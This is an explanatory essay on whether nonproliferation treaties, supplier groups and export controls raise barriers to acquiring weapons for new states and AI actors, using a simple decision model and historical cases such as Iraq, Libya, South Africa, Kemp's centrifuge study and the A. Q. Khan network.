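# Whether strict weapons regulation raises barriers to entry for new states and AI actors

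## What a barrier to entry is and how weapons rules raise one

Weapons regulation consists of treaties, agreements among exporting countries and national laws that limit who may make, own, buy or sell weapons and the equipment used to make them. The best-known rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments apply similar rules to missiles, drones and conventional arms and, in recent years, to advanced computer chips. One aim is to keep dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it, and specialists have disagreed for decades about how well the rules do that.

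In economics, a barrier to entry is an obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market. For weapons, it is anything that raises the cost, time, risk of failure or risk of exposure for an actor trying to acquire a technology that others already have. A holder is a state or firm that has the technology. An entrant is a state, firm, group or AI system that lacks it and might try to get it. A country can be a holder of one technology and an entrant for another. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan hold the technology for enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or, at high levels, for bombs), but each would be an entrant if it set out to build a nuclear weapon.

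Much of the barrier to entry would exist without regulation. Acton's 2016 survey, *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state using stolen designs and smuggled parts. Even rich countries have failed with some enrichment methods. USEC, the company that ran American enrichment, abandoned the country's laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Regulation adds to this natural barrier, and we need to estimate how much. An entrant that cannot get a licensed part has to make it or buy it through a front company, which takes longer and gives other governments more chances to notice.

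Holders can also lower the barrier without selling anything. When GE Hitachi applied for an American licence to build a commercial laser enrichment plant, it was unclear whether a profitable plant would encourage other states to develop the method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered that question the executive branch's responsibility, the executive branch ignored it, and the commission granted the licence in 2012. Acton says that, among the bodies with detailed knowledge of the process, only GE Hitachi tried to analyse the proliferation risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three of author biographies.

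The phrase "AI actors" covers both AI developers and AI agents. An AI developer is a firm or state body that builds AI systems. It needs chips, buildings, staff and money, and a government can refuse it a licence or prosecute its managers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little human direction. It may have no supplier to apply to, and if it needs only software or knowledge, customs officers have no physical goods to inspect. A rule that delays an AI developer for years could have no effect on an AI agent, so the answer for one may not hold for the other.

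### The instruments, sorted by how they work

The simplest instrument is a ban that applies to everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both prohibit all members from having the weapons, and the great majority of states have joined both. The two conventions differ in enforcement. Under the chemical convention, inspectors check that chemical plants do not make prohibited agents. Members of the biological convention are still discussing compliance and verification in a working group, and the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026) urges them to make progress.

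The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, has two classes of member. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, in return for promises about disarmament and access to civilian technology. Acton counts 184 such members as of 2014. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

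The inspections are called safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits plants and keeps accounts to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The accounting works because the quantity of uranium-235 does not change outside a reactor. What enters an enrichment plant must therefore equal what leaves it as product and waste, and a shortfall suggests that material has been diverted. Because measurements are imperfect and inspectors check only samples, they can have only statistical confidence in their findings. They also cannot stop a state that decides to divert material anyway. Acton repeats the common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks, and concludes that they deter a state only as far as it fears both discovery and the consequences.

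IAEA safeguards are more likely to detect a secret weapons programme in some countries than in others. The original safeguards agreements concentrated on sites that states had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access, including at short notice and outside declared facilities. In 2014 the protocol was in force in 118 of the 184 states.

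Article III.2 of the NPT allows a member to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards, but the treaty does not define the quoted phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen actual and potential exporters met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a meaning. According to the papers of this Zangger Committee, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), the committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the demand for safeguards. The list has no status in international law. Instead, each member (there are now 39) declared to the others that it would apply the list through its own export legislation.

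Such a body is a supplier group, in which exporting states agree on what they will not sell or will sell only on conditions. Four other supplier groups matter more today.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) counts 48 participating governments. It keeps a trigger list and a second list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as pressure gauges that work equally well in a centrifuge plant and in ordinary industry.
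- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for handling them. Australia convened it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, as its foreign minister recalls (Wong (2025), in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*), and it has grown from 15 countries to 42 and the European Union.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries formed it in 1987, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists 35 members.
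- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, among them Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

All four groups are informal and decide by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia has been using its veto to keep new items off the lists. The groups still influence countries outside their membership, many of which copy the lists. Albania and Montenegro formally pledged in 2025 to follow the Australia Group's rules without joining it.

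National export law is what binds exporters. An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign person or country. Many countries add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or is told by its government, that they may serve a weapons programme. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have domestic controls of some kind. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from sanctions, which single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. This distinction has become less clear since the United States and China began aiming export controls at each other.

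The European Union shows how a supplier group's decision comes to bind manufacturers. A common EU list sets out what needs a licence, and national authorities rule on the applications. The Australia Group used to control machines that can build continuous chains of DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 bases, and it recently lowered that threshold to 500. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU copied the change into its own list, and from 20 November 2026 a European manufacturer needs authorisation to export a machine in the new range. In the same update, the EU added items that no supplier group had agreed on, chiefly data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment. EU members had separately committed to control these items, an approach the European Commission proposed after reports of Russian vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

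### When an entrant goes ahead

These instruments work on different parts of an entrant's calculation, and a simple decision rule helps to keep the parts separate. Suppose that an entrant goes ahead if

p × V × d^T > C + q × S

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the weapon to the entrant, and T the number of years the programme takes. The yearly discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of its worth that a benefit keeps for each year of waiting. C is the cost, q the chance of exposure and S the penalty if exposure comes. The left side is what the entrant expects to gain, in today's terms, and the right side is what it expects to pay.

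The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, with d at 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | V | p | T | C | q | S | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 30 | 47 | 29 | Proceeds |
| Strict controls | 100 | 0.6 | 10 | 35 | 0.6 | 30 | 21 | 53 | Stops |
| Strict controls and a new threat | 300 | 0.6 | 10 | 35 | 0.6 | 30 | 63 | 53 | Proceeds |

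With weak controls, the left side is 0.8 × 100 × 0.9^5, or about 47, and the right side is 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 29, so the entrant proceeds. Strict controls make failure more likely, double the time, raise the cost and double the chance of exposure, so the same entrant stops. If a neighbour then starts to threaten the entrant, the weapon becomes worth three times as much to it, and it proceeds under the same strict controls.

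Rearranging the rule gives the lowest V at which an entrant goes ahead, (C + q × S) / (p × d^T), which is a reasonable measure of the barrier's height. In the example, it rises from about 61 under weak controls to about 253 under strict ones. The stricter controls therefore deter all the moderately interested entrants, which value the weapon between those two figures, but none of the desperate ones, which value it above 253. Both effects will matter when people cite particular countries as proof that controls work or fail.

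The controls also have a larger effect together than separately. If we change one value at a time in the weak-controls row, the entrant still proceeds when its chance of success falls to 0.6 (35 against 29), when the cost rises to 35 (47 against 44), or when the chance of exposure rises to 0.6 (47 against 38). Only the delay is enough to stop it alone, and by a narrow margin (28 against 29).

Delay, though, is a weaker barrier when the entrant is patient. A government that cares about the 2040s as much as about next year has a d close to 1. When d is exactly 1, the strict-controls row comes out at 60 against 53, and the entrant carries on. But even a control that only slows a programme down gives inspectors and spies more time to find it, an effect the rule as written leaves out. If the risk of discovery is the same every year and adds up to 0.3 over five years, it adds up to 0.51 over ten.

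Exposure deters an entrant only if a penalty follows. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1994, twelve years before the country's first nuclear test, and Acton judges that other governments failed to make effective use of such warnings. In the rule's terms, q was high and S was too low. Other governments could stop the threatened entrant in the third row without changing export controls by raising the penalty from 30 to about 47, provided the entrant believed they would carry it out.

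Governments do not fill in a formula like this, and several of its terms are beliefs. For example, entrants are deterred by how likely they think exposure is. The rule also treats the choice as all or nothing, but some states stop partway by hedging, which means building the capacity to make a weapon quickly without making one. A hedger gains part of V and, if every plant is open to inspectors, may run little risk of the penalty. For an AI agent, some of the terms may have no clear meaning. It is hard to say what S would be for a system with no money or liberty to lose.

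### Where the four main views disagree

McGoldrick's *Nuclear Trade Controls* describes a long-standing disagreement among specialists. Some focus on why a country wants nuclear weapons, such as security fears, domestic politics or prestige, and would reduce those motives through security guarantees and shared norms. Others focus on technical capability and would deny countries know-how and equipment. In terms of the rule, the first group would lower V, and the second would act on p, T and C. McGoldrick thinks both groups have a point.

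People who believe that denial works hold that controls shift p, T, C and q far enough to change decisions. Their strongest argument is that most countries depend on imports. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a 2007 SIPRI study by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, observed that few countries had every part of the nuclear fuel cycle and that the great majority needed foreign sources for at least some critical items. People who believe that determined entrants get through hold that the shifts are small, or that smuggling and domestic engineering soon undo them. They can cite the same study, which found that technology sold by foreign suppliers for peaceful purposes and then diverted had played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, and which classed every one of those cases as an export control failure. Known cases are a poor sample, however, because they leave out governments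 that considered what a programme would require and never started one.

A third group of analysts focuses on suppliers. One supplier's refusal does little to change p, T or C if another fills the order, so on this view the barrier depends on how firmly suppliers keep to their agreement. A supplier cartel, in which suppliers jointly restrict sales instead of competing for buyers, is easiest to imagine at a chokepoint, a necessary input that only a few can provide. When Acton wrote, vendors from just seven countries made up the international market for nuclear power reactors, while about 110 states had some ability to make the non-nuclear components used in nuclear facilities. If this view is right, controls on reactors should hold up much better than controls on components.

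The remaining view concerns V and S, the two terms that licensing officers cannot change. Its supporters think restrictions depend on what holders promise and whether they keep their word. Holders that go on treating a weapon as indispensable may lead entrants to value it more, and states that see the rules as unfair have less reason to punish anyone for breaking them. The positive version of this view, the linkage claim, is that restraint or disarmament by holders makes others more willing to accept and enforce restrictions. Its supporters could accept everything that proponents of denial say about cost and delay and still expect the barrier to fail, because a threefold rise in V was enough to cancel the effects of denial in the worked example.

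## The case that export controls make weapons slower and costlier to acquire

Most defenders of export controls accept that a determined government will probably get a weapon eventually. They still think controls are worth having, because years of delay leave time for something else to end the programme. Inspectors may find it, diplomats may settle the dispute behind it, or a new government may abandon it.

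The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, made the classic official statement of this view in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). The office judged controls "unlikely to stop a determined proliferant in the long run" but thought they could gain time for other policies to work. For example, it said that without controls, South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons, might have built dozens and been less willing to give them up, and Iraq might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It also said that refusals of foreign technology had probably slowed Argentina and Brazil until both were ready to join the nonproliferation regime.

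These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and some are better than others. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's president, told parliament in 1993 that the plan had been for seven weapons, so policy may explain the country's small arsenal better than export denial does. Argentina and Brazil fit the argument more closely. Both had military governments while their programmes were under way, and civilians took over in 1983 and 1985 respectively, so a delay of a few years could leave the decision on whether to build weapons to a civilian government.

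The Office of Technology Assessment thought export controls had their best chance against nuclear weapons, because material for a bomb is difficult and costly to produce. It thought controls could make it harder to produce good nerve agents safely and in quantity, but that a determined country would still manage it. It expected controls to do little against biological weapons, since food and drug companies everywhere use the basic equipment.

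It also conceded that the cost and delay that controls impose on entrants are probably impossible to quantify. The cost to exporters is easier to measure. In a 1992 industry survey, 42 large American exporters reported spending an average of $1.3 million a year on licensing and compliance, although many licence applications had nothing to do with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government deciding how strict to be can therefore estimate what controls cost exporters, but has only a plausible argument that they hinder entrants.

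Later assessments have reached much the same conclusion. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) concludes that denying exports has slowed determined entrants but rarely stopped them. The disagreement is mostly about how long the delay lasts, what causes it and whether anyone makes use of it.

### One pressure gauge, from the control list to the refusal

We can see where the delay comes from by following one dual-use part, a sensitive pressure gauge, through the American system of 1994.

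The gauge must first be on a control list. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on a technical description, usually with a performance threshold, and each member writes it into national law. A lower threshold covers more of the gauges that are good enough for a weapons programme, but it also covers gauges that ordinary factories buy every day.

The manufacturer then applies to the Department of Commerce for a licence. The application states what the manufacturer wants to ship, its value, the buyer and the end-user, which is the organisation that will use the gauge. Commerce can refer the application to other departments, which may have intelligence on the buyer. Officials can also check the buyer before granting the licence and again after delivery. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these checks useful in principle but found that Commerce had too few resources for them and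 planned and carried them out poorly.

In 1992 the United States approved $319.5 million of exports that it controlled because of chemical and biological weapons. It refused 24 applications, worth $7.4 million, or about 2 per cent of the total value. The refusal rate is a poor measure of how many sales the controls prevented, because companies often do not apply when they expect a refusal, and some suspicious buyers presumably never approach an American company at all.

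Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify each other when they refuse a licence for a listed dual-use item, and they undertake not to undercut the refusal. This is meant to stop the buyer from placing the same order in another member country. A small government with no intelligence on the buyer also learns that another government had reason to refuse. The office suggested that members share their approvals too, which would make it easier to spot a pattern of purchases across several countries. It expected resistance because companies would fear the information reaching their competitors.

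A buyer who has been refused can settle for an inferior gauge just below the control threshold. This costs little at first and carries little risk of exposure, since the seller may not need a licence. Later, though, the buyer faces redesign, extra testing and more frequent failures. *Calling All Actors* (Hobbs and Young, 2015) reports that entrants deliberately look for such parts and for equipment that suppliers have not yet added to the control lists.

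The buyer can instead order the right gauge through a front company, a firm that hides who the real customer is. The front company might claim that the gauge is for a drug factory, take delivery in a country with weak controls and ship it on. The buyer has to find a dishonest or careless seller and probably pay extra. Getting one gauge this way may be easy, and getting several hundred may be much harder. The seller's engineers will not visit a secret plant to repair their product, and the buyer has to deceive a seller again to get spare parts. The buyer also has to keep changing names. Hobbs and Young describe a Chinese dealer in missile-related goods, Li Fang Wei, who is believed to have used at least 13 company names and eight aliases.

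If each of these illicit purchases independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the programme, the chance of exposure is 33 per cent after 20 purchases and 87 per cent after 100. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a control that misses almost every purchase can still be a serious problem for an entrant that needs many parts.

The remaining choice is to make the gauge domestically, which avoids the foreign seller and most of the exposure but usually takes longest. The entrant needs engineers, machine tools and suitable materials, some of which may also be on control lists. Once it succeeds, it can make gauges that no supplier can withhold. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* counts such domestic development among the effects of denial, so a refusal that delays one programme may make the next one easier.

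Export controls can have other side effects. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, criticises earlier research for asking only whether a policy succeeded or failed, which leaves out dangerous reactions to it. In the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, the political scientist Stephen Herzog cites work by Daniel Salisbury on one such reaction: blanket technology restrictions often strengthen smuggling networks. These networks can then look for other customers.

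Denial also works less well when an entrant needs only a few durable machines. The Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) describes a Cold War case in which the Soviet Union obtained nine machines for $17 million. Its submarines then became about twenty times quieter, and the distance at which American crews could detect them fell from about a hundred miles to five. The US Department of Defense put the cost of compensating at $30 billion. The case suggests how expensive one leak can be, though it does not prove that the machines caused the whole improvement.

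### Catch-all controls and the discovery of Iraq's programme

Buyers can read a control list and order something that is not on it. Until 1992 this was easy for nuclear programmes, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines covered only equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Entrants bought dual-use equipment piece by piece, and no single order looked alarming. Inspectors who went through Iraq's nuclear sites after the Gulf War found vacuum equipment from Leybold, a German company. The group responded in 1992 by publishing a list of dual-use goods.

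Even a longer list leaves some items out, so governments use catch-all controls to cover unlisted goods bound for a weapons programme, such as a gauge just below the list's threshold. The United States already had such a rule for nuclear exports. Around the time of the Gulf War, the George H. W. Bush administration extended this approach to chemical, biological and missile programmes through its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative.

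By 1994, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the American government had never penalised a company for failing to apply for a licence despite supposedly knowing about a weapons programme. But officials had stopped questionable sales by warning the seller, so in practice the rule worked when intelligence agencies heard about an order in time. Companies complained that officials sometimes warned one seller but not its competitors, who could then take the order.

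When the government has no intelligence on a buyer, the rule depends on exporters recognising a bad customer, and many are poorly prepared to do so. Hobbs and Young cite a British government study of more than 500 firms, in which small and medium-sized companies understood export controls much less well than large ones. More than half the firms said the main obstacle to understanding the controls was that the rules did not seem relevant to them. A company may also calculate that a small fine for a first offence would cost less than a compliance programme. Leybold's experience suggests that bad publicity can be a heavier penalty than a fine, since the company lost major contracts in Japan and the United States after the discoveries in Iraq.

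### Did nuclear programmes slow down?

Nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have taken much longer than earlier ones. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) compared dedicated nuclear weapons projects begun before and after 1970. All the earlier projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that governments had launched since 1970, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about seventeen years on average. The real slowdown may be larger, because these averages leave out the seven projects that had not produced a weapon.

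The date fits the case for controls, since the NPT came into force in 1970 and exporters started work on their first common list the following year. But ten projects is a small number, and the states that started later differed from the earlier ones in many ways besides their access to suppliers. For example, the early group included the world's leading industrial powers.

*Frustration and Delay* (2019), by Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, examines how supply-side controls could have "secondary effects" beyond the time lost in replacing a part. Her book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) argues that leaders repeatedly decide to speed up or reverse a weapons programme, rather than making one decision at the start and then rushing until it succeeds or fails.

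If this is right, a longer programme gives leaders more occasions to change their minds. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the government drops the programme, because of an election, a budget crisis or an offer from an ally. The chance that it gives up is 30 per cent over seven years and 58 per cent over seventeen. The delay almost doubles the chance of abandonment, even though no refusal made the weapon impossible to build. The earlier example leaves out this effect because, under its decision rule, the entrant chooses only once.

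Koch's book follows nine countries across three periods: the Soviet Union, France and Israel in a permissive period; Sweden, South Korea and India in a period of transition; and Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil under the nonproliferation regime. All three countries in the permissive period got the bomb, as did one in the transition (India) and two under the regime (Pakistan and South Africa). The number did not fall steadily, but three countries per period are too few to establish a decline anyway. Case studies are better suited to explaining why leaders sped up or stopped.

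South Korea's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of export controls. In 1976 the country gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Supporters of export controls can fairly count this as a success, since South Korea had no such plant and needed a foreign supplier. But it made the decision under heavy pressure from the United States, which it depended on for its defence. Without that pressure, a French refusal might only have led South Korea to try another seller or build the plant itself.

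### Denial or bad management

Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to poor management rather than export controls. In his account, the states that started later were more likely to have rulers who faced few institutional limits and who interfered with their scientists by rewarding loyalty and demanding impossible schedules. He argues that scientists who might have solved the technical problems lost their professional motivation or hid their failures.

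Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016) reached a related conclusion about Iraq and Libya in *Unclear Physics*, using documents and interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. She stresses state capacity, including a government's ability to supervise a complicated project and judge whether it is going well. Both countries had autocratic leaders who wanted a weapon, but only Iraq came close to getting one.

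Libya is harder for defenders of export controls to explain. It bought centrifuge equipment from the black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave up its programme in 2003. A shortage of imports cannot explain why Libya didn't use equipment it already had. Defenders can answer that a weak state also needs its suppliers' help to install and repair equipment, and that smugglers are bad at providing this. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the same controls would have delayed a more capable state much less.

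The evidence from Iraq is mixed. The Leybold equipment shows that Iraq could buy a good deal abroad, which suggests that poor management slowed its progress. Yet for much of the 1980s Iraq put its main effort into separating uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The method needed little equipment that was on the control lists at the time. If Iraq chose it partly for that reason, export controls contributed to the delay separately from any mismanagement.

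Export controls and bad management may also compound each other's delays. For example, a well-run programme might take seven years without controls and a badly run one ten. Strict controls might then block five essential parts, one after another. If good managers need a year to replace each part and bad managers need three, the controls delay the well-run programme by five years and the badly run one by fifteen.

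| | No controls | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run programme | 7 years | 12 years |
| Badly run programme | 10 years | 25 years |

The badly run programme under strict controls takes 18 years longer than the well-run programme without them. Lifting the controls would save it 15 years, and better management would save it 13. These savings add up to 28 years because 10 years of the delay occur only when both causes are present, so they are counted twice. When causes overlap like this, the delay can't be divided into a share due to the controls and a share due to management, but we can still ask how much faster a particular programme would have gone with open access to suppliers.

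Records from inside a weapons programme could help show whether export denials or bad management delayed it. If work stopped when a supplier refused a part and resumed when a replacement arrived, the denial caused at least that delay. If other unfinished work was holding up the workshops at the same time, the missing part may have added no delay. A researcher could also compare delays in imported parts with delays in parts that the same organisation made from unrestricted materials. Bad management should delay both, while denial should mainly delay the imports.

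Another test is to look at capable states under strict controls. South Africa, the obvious candidate, offers little support for the view that controls slow weapons programs. It began research on nuclear explosives in 1971 and had its first complete device by 1979, close to the average time for projects begun before 1970, even though it was increasingly isolated. But the Office of Technology Assessment notes that South Africa still received secret foreign assistance with enrichment, although its method relied less on imports than Pakistan's.

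These comparisons, like the list of known cases, leave out governments that never started a weapons program. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions research has the same gap, because when a threat of sanctions works, none are imposed, and the visible cases are mostly those in which the threat failed. For export controls, the missing evidence would be in cabinet papers from countries where officials estimated the cost of a bomb and ministers decided against building one. Those papers would have to show that the difficulty of buying equipment was among the ministers' reasons.

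## The case that determined states get the technology anyway

Most sceptics accept that export controls delay an entrant. They argue that the delay gets shorter every decade because ordinary countries gain industrial skill while weapons technology stays the same. The requirements for building a simple atomic bomb have changed little since 1945, but many countries that had few engineers at that time now have engineering schools, precision machine tools and computers. A control that stopped most of them in 1970 may stop few of them today, even if no government has relaxed it.

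Under the earlier decision rule, an entrant facing strict controls went ahead only if it valued the weapon above about 253. Suppose that thirty years of industrial growth raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, shorten the programme from ten years to five and cut the cost from 35 to 20. The threshold falls to about 80, even though the chance of exposure and the penalty are unchanged. If the entrant also halves its chance of exposure by making parts at home, the threshold falls to 61, the same as the earlier threshold under weak controls.

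Governments can try to raise the barrier again by controlling more goods, but harmonising a new control internationally takes two years or more, according to *Export Control as National Security Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology. The larger problem is that a more skilled entrant can manage with more ordinary goods, and governments can't require a licence for everything a factory buys.

The fullest evidence for the sceptics is in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) by R. Scott Kemp, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation. Kemp studied the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. He told MIT News that technology had once been a barrier to building centrifuges but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

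### Why the gas centrifuge became the main worry

The United States enriched much of its early bomb uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers many times. According to Kemp's article, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Krass recalls in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that people assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford such plants, so they worried much more about plutonium.

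A centrifuge separates far more uranium-235 at each step than diffusion does, so a plant needs fewer steps, less space and much less electricity. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. That is less than a tenth of Acton's estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars. Part of the gap is probably because Kemp prices a small plant of basic machines, while Acton prices a whole development effort. A middle-income government could afford either sum.

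Centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so a government can have a good civilian reason for owning them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a country could switch a declared fuel plant to making weapons material faster than other governments could respond. It could also hide an undeclared plant from inspectors in a building that looks like any other factory.

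Centrifuge technology spread partly through American carelessness. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because its researchers could not make them run reliably. After the war, German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union, including the engineer Gernot Zippe, solved the mechanical problems. The Soviets released Zippe in 1956, and he later repeated the work at the University of Virginia under an American government contract. His progress reports seem to have been unclassified (Wellerstein, *Zippe's Centrifuges*, 2012).

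In February 1960, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that centrifuges could enable 20 to 30 more countries to produce uranium-235, according to a summary in the Wilson Center's *Wells, Algie A*. The United States persuaded every Western research programme to classify its work, but Zippe's reports were already circulating, and within a decade nine countries had working centrifuges.

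### Twenty countries with centrifuges

Kemp compared the histories of centrifuge development in twenty countries, using interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen of them and once-secret American and British government studies. His chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (ed. Sokolski, 2014) reports that seventeen of the twenty began with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen countries developed such machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number at thirteen in his summary (in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*), but the difference does not affect the argument.

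The teams were often tiny. The American and British programmes of 1960 each had at most 15 technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges when they started. Both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia was the slowest of the unaided countries, taking almost six years, but its team began with three people and never had more than six. Unaided programmes with known dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11. Most of these programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Kemp expects a modern team to find the work easier.

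He concludes that basic centrifuges are within reach of nearly any country, including many developing ones. He thinks the remaining obstacle for a few states is organisation, which is close to the view that poor management slows weapons programmes. He would keep export controls because they restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and because they make things harder for badly organised states. But he wants policy to concentrate on governments' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, by easing the security threats they face and making the pursuit of a bomb shameful rather than prestigious.

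Kemp's strongest evidence for this may be how few of these countries built bombs with their centrifuges. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed the technology but built no bombs. If so many countries could enrich uranium and chose not to arm, a lack of equipment cannot have held them back. Kemp points instead to their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and to norms against nuclear weapons.

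Kemp rightly criticises policymakers for drawing lessons only from the latest cases of proliferation, but his own sample of twenty countries includes only those that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. It leaves out countries that tried and failed, or looked at the problem and gave up. The successful countries' average of 25 months is therefore weak evidence of how likely a country picked at random would be to succeed. The most detailed evidence on small teams also comes from the United States, Britain and Australia, where a few engineers could draw on nearby universities and skilled suppliers.

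Kemp also defines foreign assistance narrowly. Almost all the programmes that began after 1960 used the reports that Zippe had written for the American government, which Kemp does not count as assistance. That is reasonable for predicting what a country could do now, since nobody can withdraw the reports. But his history does not show that these countries would have managed in 25 months if the United States had kept the reports secret. It could even support strict control of information about a new technology whose details are still secret.

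The time measured in Kemp's study also ends when a government has a good centrifuge, well before it has a weapon. It still has to build many more centrifuges, run them together reliably, supply them with uranium in the right form and turn the product into a bomb that works. How much this weakens Kemp's conclusion depends on which step is hardest. Oelrich and Barzashka say in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that the simplest uranium bomb is easy to fabricate and that producing the uranium was historically the extraordinary challenge. If they are right, making enrichment easy removes most of the barrier to building a weapon.

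Iran suggests that the later steps can still take a long time. It received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 and began testing its first complete group of 164 machines only in April 2006. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium but no known weapon. Some of the delay was technical, and some was political, including a suspension of enrichment that began in 2003. Iran may also have chosen to keep the option of building a weapon without building one. The 25-month average would have been a very poor predictor of Iran's progress.

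Hymans had criticised this way of thinking two years before Kemp's article appeared, calling it "proliferation determinism", the belief that a bomb is now fairly easy to build and that more nuclear states are therefore inevitable. The label does not quite fit Kemp, who thinks many states could enrich uranium but most will choose not to arm. They still disagree about how many governments could run such a project well. Kemp thinks only a small subset would fail, whereas Hymans sees mismanagement as the usual problem.

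### The Khan network

In the 1970s, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* dates his access to classified centrifuge designs to 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he built an enrichment plant with parts from European companies. David Albright, a specialist in illicit nuclear trade, said at a Carnegie event that most of the companies that supplied Khan did not know what they were contributing to.

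Khan then turned his purchasing network into a sales business. The table combines accounts of his customers from Carnegie and from Wood and colleagues.

| Country | What the network offered or sold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2,000 first-generation centrifuges, offered in 1987 | Bought only a few, along with designs |
| Libya | A plant of 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more and a weapon design | Bought them, then gave up its programme in 2003 |
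| North Korea | Centrifuges, parts and designs | Acquired them and later revealed an enrichment plant |
| Iraq | Centrifuge technology | Refused, fearing a sting operation |
| South Africa | Centrifuge designs, offered by an associate in 1989 | Refused because of the price |

No supplier group could bind a seller like Khan's network, whose members worked mostly for profit and could move production to countries with weak export laws. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed. Albright thought higher officials had backed the transfers to North Korea but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

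American and British intelligence agencies eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 they had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and gave inspectors evidence about its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. According to Carnegie's summary, few participants were punished and even the leaders were treated leniently. In the decision rule, S was low for suppliers as well as entrants.

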